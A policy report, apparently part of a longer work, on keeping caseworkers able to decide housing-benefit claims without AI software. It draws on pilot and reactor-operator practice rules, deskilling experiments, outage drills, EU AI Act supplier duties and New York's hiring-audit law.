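A month of adding up incomes by hand may teach a recruit to spot errors, but the skill will fade unless the office keeps assigning work that uses it. Airlines, nuclear plants and airport checkpoints have assigned such work for decades, though not all check whether people do it.

### Three landings every 90 days

An American airline may not use a pilot who hasn't made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule allows landings in an approved simulator to count. Pilots who fall short must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can ask for more before certifying them as proficient.

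Requiring three landings a quarter is inexpensive and easy to enforce. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. But the requirement is low. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study would have met it easily, and they still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. Landings also give little practice at keeping track of the flight, the skill at which Casner's pilots did worst.

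### Rehearsing the failures

The United States requires much more of nuclear reactor operators. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators at a power plant must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before they return, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts at most two years.

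The rules list 27 things for operators to practise if they apply to their plant, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. Many are failures, such as a loss of cooling water or a fault in an automatic control system. Operators can rehearse these on a simulator that behaves like their own plant, and those who do badly get extra training. The regulator can also approve a different programme. This training is expensive, and the rules don't show how many accidents it prevents, but a plant that follows them finds out each year which operators can still do the job.

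A test is less informative when people know its contents in advance. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that pilots repeat some hand-flown exercises so often that the results may not reflect their underlying skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Supporters of "competency-based" training, which assesses general abilities such as managing workload, make a similar complaint about fixed lists of tasks. According to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods*, the FAA supports the principles of this training but has not fully adopted it.

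The housing office could keep its own list of failures to rehearse: the wage register goes down, the document reader misreads payslips, or a colleague leaves 40 files half-finished. Caseworkers should know what is on the list but not which failure they will rehearse next.

### Encouragement that nobody measured

The FAA has relied on encouragement to get pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. After an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors, it issued *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety notice asking airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for instance when their workload was low. A second notice, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), suggested that pilots sometimes hand-fly the whole departure and arrival. It left the decision to the captain, who can consider weather, traffic and tiredness. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month,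 unless scientific evidence supports them.

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not checked whether the first notice led to more hand-flying. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One pilot who conducted checks for the FAA said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded. The FAA has since required more hand-flown manoeuvres in simulator training.

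If managers at the housing office ask caseworkers to decide claims by hand "when time allows", the practice probably won't happen. Caseworkers may not feel any need for it, either. In a board-game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played with an AI's help rated their own unaided play more highly than people who had never had that help, but they didn't reliably play better. The office should put practice in the weekly schedule and count it in the log.

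### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see the weapons they look for, so many airports use threat image projection. It adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a weapon, they press a button and learn at once whether it was one of the stored pictures. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to proposals for radar monitors and factory inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

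Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the fakes were also better at catching testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. At first, it took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is good enough for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images per screener.

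This is good evidence that fake images measure skill, but not that they maintain it. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes them as a way to keep officers' skills sharp. *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, from the British security research centre CREST, cautions that they may not yet look real enough to make screeners expect more threats. Detection of the fakes rose over the four years in Buser's data, but the screeners may just have learned to recognise the pictures.

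The housing office tests its caseworkers by slipping old wrongful refusals into their queues. Each caseworker confirms about 1,000 refusals a year, so planting files at 3% would give each of them 30 a year. Collecting 100 results for one person would take more than three years, but the office as a whole would have 600 after one year.

Some planted files should be correct refusals, because a caseworker who overturned everything would get full marks on a set containing only wrongful refusals. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out a similar problem in an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, who gave 289 medical students different kinds of AI help and then tested them without it. On the 30 test cases that mattered most, the right answer was always "positive", so students could improve their scores just by saying "positive" more often.

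### Practising alongside an AI

People who work with an AI system can practise on ordinary cases by deciding them before they see the system's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduce reliance on wrong advice, but the experiments are usually too short to show whether they preserve skill. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment of about 15 minutes in which people give their own judgement first and receive no AI advice on some tasks. The method is also slow. If the caseworkers spent half an hour deciding each of the 20,000 refusals for themselves, they would need 10,000 hours, nearly a third of their time.

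*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which some students had to write a reason before accepting or rejecting each of an AI's writing suggestions. Asking for a written reason would be easier, but people can copy the software's reason, as the caseworker did in March.

Another option is to schedule sessions without the AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating aided and unaided work, but did not test it. In a computer simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doing 10% of tasks without AI raised people's capability by 37%, and doing 20% raised it by 92%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people learn and forget, so they justify running a trial but not prescribing a specific percentage.

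The best-tested practice is to give learners explanations or hints instead of answers. In Bastani's trial with school students, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm caused by the ordinary one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares newer trials. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm likewise fell mainly on people who asked for solutions rather than hints. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, though, people chose how to use the AI.

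Feedback can change those choices. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant handed less of the work to it. They then did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of help with logic puzzles. People used less help when it cost more, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

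These results also support reserving some claims for newcomers, even though the software could decide them well. Suppose the office hires five people in a year and each decides ten claims a week by hand for the first three months. That takes 650 claims, less than 1% of the year's total. The software could explain a rule or point to a document the newcomer had missed, but it would not propose a decision. An experienced caseworker would check each claim before the letter went out.

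### Two claims a week

For everyone else, suppose the office sets aside 2% of applications for caseworkers to decide by hand before they see the software's answer. That makes 2,000 claims a year, or about two a week for each of the twenty caseworkers. At half an hour per claim, that takes about an hour of a 32-hour week.

Of 100 random applications, the software will approve about 80 and wrongly refuse only about one. If both of a caseworker's weekly claims were random, they would mostly practise on easy approvals and might see a case like the March one once a year. It would be better to pick one claim at random and another that is difficult, for example because it has conflicting income figures or a weak match in the wage register. Only the random claims can then count towards the office's estimate of its error rate.

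Two claims a week is probably enough to keep an experienced caseworker familiar with the rules and forms, but probably too little for someone still learning. It won't cover rare problems unless the office includes them on purpose. It is also far less than other fields require or recommend. A reactor operator's minimum of 56 hours a quarter would be enough time for 112 claims, while this schedule provides 25. The lowest share in the simulation, 10%, would mean 10,000 claims and 5,000 hours. The 2% figure is also the kind of quota the FAA warns against, since no evidence supports it.

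Four times a year, the city could switch the software off for half a day and have everyone handle the morning's applications by hand, including the letters and the queue. This would let staff practice running the whole office, which they don't learn from working on separate claims.

### Practising on real people's claims

Applicants don't volunteer to have their claims used for practice. If caseworkers get 90% of claims right by hand, and the office sends out their decisions without checking them, about 200 of the 2,000 practice claims would be decided wrongly. On the same claims, the software would wrongly refuse about 20 people and wrongly approve an unknown number.

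Nobody should receive a decision based only on a caseworker's practice attempt. The caseworker records a decision and a reason, and then the software shows its own. If the decisions match, the letter goes out. If they differ, a second caseworker decides from the evidence without knowing which decision was the software's. Practice claims should therefore get better decisions than ordinary ones, because both a person and the software examine each claim before it can be refused.

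The office should still leave urgent claims out of practice, keep the normal deadlines and tell applicants how it handles practice cases. It should also check whose claims it picks, because difficult claims may come disproportionately from people with several jobs or foreign documents, and those people shouldn't have to wait longer so that caseworkers can learn.

### A week without the software

If the software fails for a week, caseworkers will have to process 2,000 applications by hand. At half an hour each, that takes 1,000 hours, but the twenty caseworkers have only 640 between them, even if they drop everything else. It would take 32 people to keep up, and with twenty, 720 applications would still be waiting by Friday.

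The city needn't employ 12 extra people for that, because most applicants can wait a week. Suppose 30% can't, perhaps because their rent is due. Those 600 claims take 300 hours, a week's work for ten caseworkers. If a fifth of the staff are ill or on holiday in a typical week, the office needs 13 people who have passed the unaided test. If the wage register fails too and each claim takes 45 minutes, it needs 15 caseworkers at work, and so 19 on the staff who have passed the test.

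Now suppose five experienced caseworkers retire. The remaining 15 could handle the first kind of week but not the second, and replacements may need three months to learn what counts as income. The office would also lose the people best able to check everyone else's practice. It should therefore hire replacements before the five leave, and have the five write notes on their hardest cases.

Retired caseworkers could help in an emergency if they stay in practice. Reactor operators whose practice has lapsed must work 40 supervised hours before they return to duty. A similar rule for caseworkers would take up more than the whole week of the outage, so retirees would have to do some paid work on claims every quarter beforehand. Another city could also lend staff, but not if it uses the same supplier, because its software may well have failed the same morning.

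### Is it worth the money?

The main objection is that practice costs money and may make today's work worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reasonably argues that people with AI are often more capable than people without it, and that the field evidence that they lose skill is thin and contested. Judging by Casner's pilots, an airline that encourages hand-flying accepts slightly less precise flying on ordinary days in return for pilots who can cope when the automation fails.

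The table shows what the housing office's schedule would cost, leaving out the extra training for recruits.

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Deciding 2,000 claims by hand | 1,000 |
| Going over each result for ten minutes | 333 |
| Second decisions on about 220 disagreements | 110 |
| Four half-day drills for twenty people | 320 |
| Total | 1,763 |

Practice takes 5.5% of the caseworkers' time, worth about €63,000 at €36 an hour. The office could spend the same hours on about 440 four-hour reviews of randomly chosen refusals. Since 5% of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, the reviews would correct about 18. Practice would do about as well even if all 2,000 claims were chosen at random, since they would include about 20 wrongful refusals and caseworkers who are right nine times out of ten would catch about 18.

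Practice is more valuable for daily work than for outages, because caseworkers need the same skills to catch the software's mistakes and decide appeals. Outages alone wouldn't justify the expense. If the software failed for a week once every five years, the city would have spent more than €300,000 on practice to prepare for that week. It could instead pay all 600 urgent applicants an average month's benefit while they waited. About 480 of them would qualify anyway, so the city would lose only about €36,000 on the rest. This would be much cheaper for a short failure, but it wouldn't work for one lasting months.

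The objection to practising on real cases without AI is stronger where nobody can check the work before it does harm. A second caseworker can correct a practice decision before the letter goes out, but if a doctor misses a polyp while practising without AI, the patient may not be examined again for years. If the AI does help find polyps, doctors should practise on recordings instead.

The city can test whether practice preserves skill at all. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes measuring teams' skill, introducing a checking tool to them in random order, and later testing them without it. A separate random draw would decide who gets extra training. The housing office could draw lots to give ten caseworkers two practice claims a week and the other ten none, then compare their scores in the six-monthly tests. Several cities should run the trial together,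 because twenty people are too few to reveal a small difference. If the caseworkers who don't practise keep their skills, the office can use the practice hours for appeals.

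## Turning the mechanisms into requirements that can be tested

A practice schedule can be abandoned in the first busy month unless somebody has to show that caseworkers followed it. Records, appeals and handoffs can be neglected in the same way. If the city promises only to "keep adequate records" or "maintain appropriate skills", nobody can ever show that the housing office broke the promise, because nobody has defined what would count as breaking it.

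A testable requirement needs an owner, a measure, a threshold and a test. The owner is one named official with the money and authority to fix the problem. The measure is what somebody counts, and the threshold is the point at which the count becomes unacceptable. The test is how someone other than the owner gets the count. The table gives one requirement for each mechanism, with illustrative thresholds.

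| Mechanism | Requirement | Owner | Illustrative threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | A clerk new to the case can reconstruct any refusal still open to challenge | Head of records | Two hours each; fewer than three failures in 60 attempts a year | An auditor draws five refusals a month |
| Appeal | A wrongly refused applicant gets the right decision and the money | Head of appeals | 45 days; at least eight of 12 test appeals end in a payment order | One test applicant a month |
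| Handoff | When the software stops, caseworkers take over every urgent file | Operations manager | One hour; no letters sent after the stop | Two unannounced stops a year |
| Practice | Enough caseworkers can decide claims unaided | Training manager | 13 of the 20 get at least 32 of 40 test cases right | Six-monthly tests; one day a year by hand |

To set real thresholds, the city should start with how quickly the harm arrives. If landlords in the city usually begin eviction after a month of missed rent, 45 days is too slow for an appeal, even if the law allows it. Legal limits, such as the 45 days for a review in Colorado's August draft, are useful where nobody knows how soon the harm will come. The office should also measure its own performance before the software goes live, to learn what its staff can already do.

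The threshold then has to suit the size of the test. Suppose the city could tolerate 1% of its records being unusable, but not 10%. With 60 attempts a year, an office at 1% would have three or more failures only about 2% of the time, while an office at 10% would have them about 95% of the time, so three failures is a good threshold. For appeals, the target is eight successes out of 12 because reviewers who catch 80% of errors would miss a target of ten about 44% of the time by chance. The council should settle these numbers before anyone sees a result, since the officials who will have to answer for a failure have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

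### Four drills

In the first drill, a clerk has two hours to reconstruct an old decision. The auditor should draw the case from the post room's list of letters, because a draw from the log would miss any refusal that was never logged. The clerk has to find the figures and their sources, the model and policy versions, and the person who approved the threshold, then replay the decision and get the same result. The attempt fails if any of these records is missing, if the result differs, or if a supplier has withdrawn the old model. Since a replay repeats any mistake in the record, the clerk should also say whether the evidence supports the decision and send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

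In the second drill, a volunteer appeals a refusal while posing as a tenant the auditor has invented. The auditor puts a stranger's wages in the tenant's file and gives the volunteer only the refusal letter to work from. One payments manager knows about the test and can stop any money from going out. Some volunteers should telephone instead of writing, or speak the language poorly. The drill fails if the volunteer can't find out which figure to dispute, waits more than 45 days, or wins but no payment order follows.

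Test calls can uncover faults that an organisation has overlooked in its own data. Newsday reports that state auditors made 25 calls to a domestic violence hotline, and a fifth of them failed to connect. The hotline's logs then showed that 170 of 2,814 calls (6%) had failed over 60 days. The auditors' failure rate was much higher, so a few test calls are more useful for finding a fault than for estimating how often it occurs.

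For the third drill, someone outside the office chooses a time and has the software switched off without warning. Netflix runs a similar test with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. At the housing office, existing payments must continue and every urgent file must have a caseworker within the hour. The drill fails if a letter scheduled for midnight still goes out, if an agent can still edit files, or if nobody knows who is in charge. The office should rehearse on a test copy first, and an observer should be able to end the drill if it is about to harm an applicant.

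The fourth drill is to run a whole day by hand. The twenty caseworkers can't clear all 400 claims, but they should be able to decide the 120 or so urgent ones, which take 60 hours in total. The drill fails if an urgent claim is still waiting at closing time, or if colleagues who check the decisions before the letters go out find more mistakes than in the test before launch. Caseworkers should work without the supplier's screens and search tools that day, so that the drill resembles a real outage.

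The four drills would take roughly 400 hours a year, a little over 1% of the caseworkers' time. Caseworkers would spend about a third of those hours deciding real claims.

### What should follow a failure

The city should write down the consequences of failing a drill before the first one is held. After one failure, the owner might have 30 days to find the cause, fix it and pass the same drill. After a second failure, the city should suspend some or all of the system.

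The office has too few caseworkers to suspend all of the software's decisions for long, so managers would not take the threat seriously. Suspending only the refusals is much more practical. The software could go on approving claims while caseworkers decided the 80 or so a day that it would have refused, without seeing its score. That would take 40 hours a day, less than a third of the staff's time. The software's wrongful approvals would continue, but nobody would lose a home because of them.

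Some failures justify stopping all use of the software immediately. If the stop switch doesn't work, or somebody has altered the log, the office no longer knows what the software is doing. The council's auditor should decide when to restart it, since the benefits manager will be under pressure to clear the queue.

The law may also require the city to suspend the system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that under the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system whose use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and must inform the provider and the authorities. Once that duty applies, a drill that uncovers hundreds of wrongful refusals could well trigger it.

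### Dividing the duties among suppliers

The city buys its software from a developer, which rents a language model from a second company and gets wage data from a national register. If a clerk can't reconstruct a decision, each of these organizations may be able to blame another. The city should therefore make one of its own officials responsible for each requirement, whichever company does the work, because the applicant deals only with the city.

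The AI Act gives most duties to the provider, but a deployer can take them on by accident. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* (2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a city that buys a tool for sorting post and then uses it to refuse claims might become a provider.

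Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical help they will give, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains. In the housing case, that agreement would be between the developer and the language-model company. The city needs its own contract because it would not be a party to that agreement.

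| What the city must be able to do | What the contract should give it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct a decision | Copies of every supplier's logs within one working day; old versions until the time for appeals has passed; notice before any change |
| Explain and correct it | The original source of each figure; reruns with corrected figures |
| Stop the software | A switch the city controls, which also ends the agents' permissions; open files in a readable form |
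| Work without it | The city's own data in an ordinary format; the right to run drills without notice |

The developer should have to get matching terms from its own suppliers, because general assurances are not enough. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) notes that Colorado's August draft would require a deployer to disclose where its data came from, and that a vendor's standard promise to have collected the data lawfully would not tell the deployer this. The city should also run all four drills before it accepts the software, and hold back part of the price until the software passes, because a right to old model versions is of little use if the supplier has deleted them.

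### Where to keep the evidence

Drill results are easier to judge against a written statement of what they are supposed to prove. Engineers provide this with a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British regulators have required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

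The housing office's main claim might be that people it wrongly refuses get their money before they lose their homes. Narrower claims about records, appeals, handoffs and skill would support it, each with its drill results. The document should also state the doubts, such as that the office estimates its error rate from 400 cases, give or take two percentage points, and has never tried to work without the software for a week. If the document lists no such gaps, the writers may well have left them out.

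A quality-management system is an organisation's procedures for collecting evidence like this, acting on it and keeping it up to date. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one, and EN 18286 is the European standard for it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the EU's Official Journal to 14 October. Providers who follow the standard therefore now have the presumption of compliance that comes with such a listing.

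Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286* that a provider can use the same procedures for all its products but must keep separate evidence for each AI system. The separate evidence is useful to a city, which needs to know about the one system it bought. The October 2025 draft of the standard has clauses on supply chains, changes to a system, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and "nonconformities", meaning failures to meet a requirement. The office could treat a failed drill as a nonconformity and record the cause, the repair and a date for repeating the drill.

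The standard is written for providers, though, so a city that only uses a system doesn't have to follow it. It also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, which is narrower than making good decisions. Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells certification, but even they say the standard is not a procedure for assessing the product itself. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) adds that most providers may assess their own compliance if they document it thoroughly. So the city should ask the developer for model 4.2's test results as well as any certificate.

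### When the requirements pull against each other

A time limit on appeals can easily turn into a quota for reviewers. At four hours per appeal, a reviewer finishes eight in a 32-hour week. Suppose a manager demands 15, leaving just over two hours for each, and the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%. With 290 appeals a year, 100 of them from people wrongly refused, the office saves about 540 hours, worth roughly €19,500. But 20 more people lose appeals they should have won. At €300 a month each, they lose €72,000 in the first year, and the quota looks efficient because that loss doesn't appear in the office's accounts.

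The deadline should therefore apply to the office, which can add reviewers, rather than to individual reviewers. Managers should see reviewers' speed only alongside their catch rate on planted cases. Reviewers should be able to take longer when they need to, as long as the applicant gets interim payments during the wait.

Recording before acting can also conflict with the need to act quickly, though at the housing office this happens only when the log has failed. Refusals can wait until it works again, but urgent payments should go out with a paper note for staff to enter later, because someone may lose their flat if a payment is late. In a car about to hit a pedestrian, the software has to brake first and save the record afterwards.

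If managers use drill results to discipline caseworkers, staff will warn each other about test applicants and stop reporting their own mistakes. The office should hold the owner of the requirement responsible for the result and use individual scores only for training. This makes it harder to deal with a careless caseworker, because the office would have to establish the carelessness from that person's ordinary work.

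### Paperwork that protects the organisation

A more serious criticism of compliance systems than their cost is that the documents can protect an organisation from the people it harms. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, argued that employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures largely as symbols, and that judges came to accept the mere existence of these procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Similarly, a thick file of logs and sign-offs might help a city defeat a challenge from the woman refused in March.

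Safety cases can also become paperwork exercises. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had treated the work as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

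Some proposed checks on AI would be just as easy to satisfy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs each legal requirement with a way to verify it. For the quality policy, an assessor confirms that top management has issued a formal document with objectives and commitments, which an office could write in an afternoon. The paper also calls for periodic internal audits, which are more demanding but can still consist of checking that other documents exist.

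Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that audit trails don't show whether anybody understood a decision or accepted responsibility for it. Shabad's proposed test is whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without notes. This seems to unfairly favor confident talkers over honest people with poor memories. Shabad's main example, Danske Bank, also supports keeping better records. Denmark's financial regulator found that the bank had documented its decisions so poorly that its directors couldn't answer some of the regulator's questions. It would be fairer to let the housing manager read the file, then ask why the threshold moved to 45 and what would persuade the city to move it back.

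### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to regulate hiring software mainly through published documents. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum.

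For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other employers had broken the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its software has enough influence on hiring to be covered. Two employers could use the same tool and reach opposite answers. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers may be safer withholding an audit that shows a bad ratio, because it could help somebody sue them for discrimination.

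The audits that employers did publish were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. Some used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool.

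Missing data also made many of the ratios unreliable. Suppose 60 more people in the example above had applied without stating their sex. If all 60 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.5 if the tool rejected them all and 1.25 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of range wherever they could, and 70% of the ranges extended below 0.8. The 70% figure assumes the worst case, in which everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they assumed that these people resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

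Enforcement depended mostly on complaints. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audited the city's enforcement up to June 2025, called it "ineffective". In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city. Most of the calls never reached the department responsible, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells the bias audits the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection.) The department had checked 32 companies and found little wrong, but the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among them. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why so few people complained.

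The city also struggles to keep track of its own software. A later state report found that the city relied on its agencies to tell it which AI tools they used (City & State, 2026).

These findings show how a mechanism can exist only on paper. The employer decides whether the rule applies, hires the auditor and controls what the public sees, and the law itself sets no consequence for a bad result. The findings don't show whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think researchers can't find out from what employers publish.

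An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing such arrangements can make a large difference. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

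Wrongful refusals are harder to measure than smoke, but the city can use the same method and have someone else repeat some of its auditor's checks. Anyone can then test whether the office's mechanisms work by asking which drill the office last failed and what it changed afterwards. If the office has never failed a drill, the drills are probably too easy.
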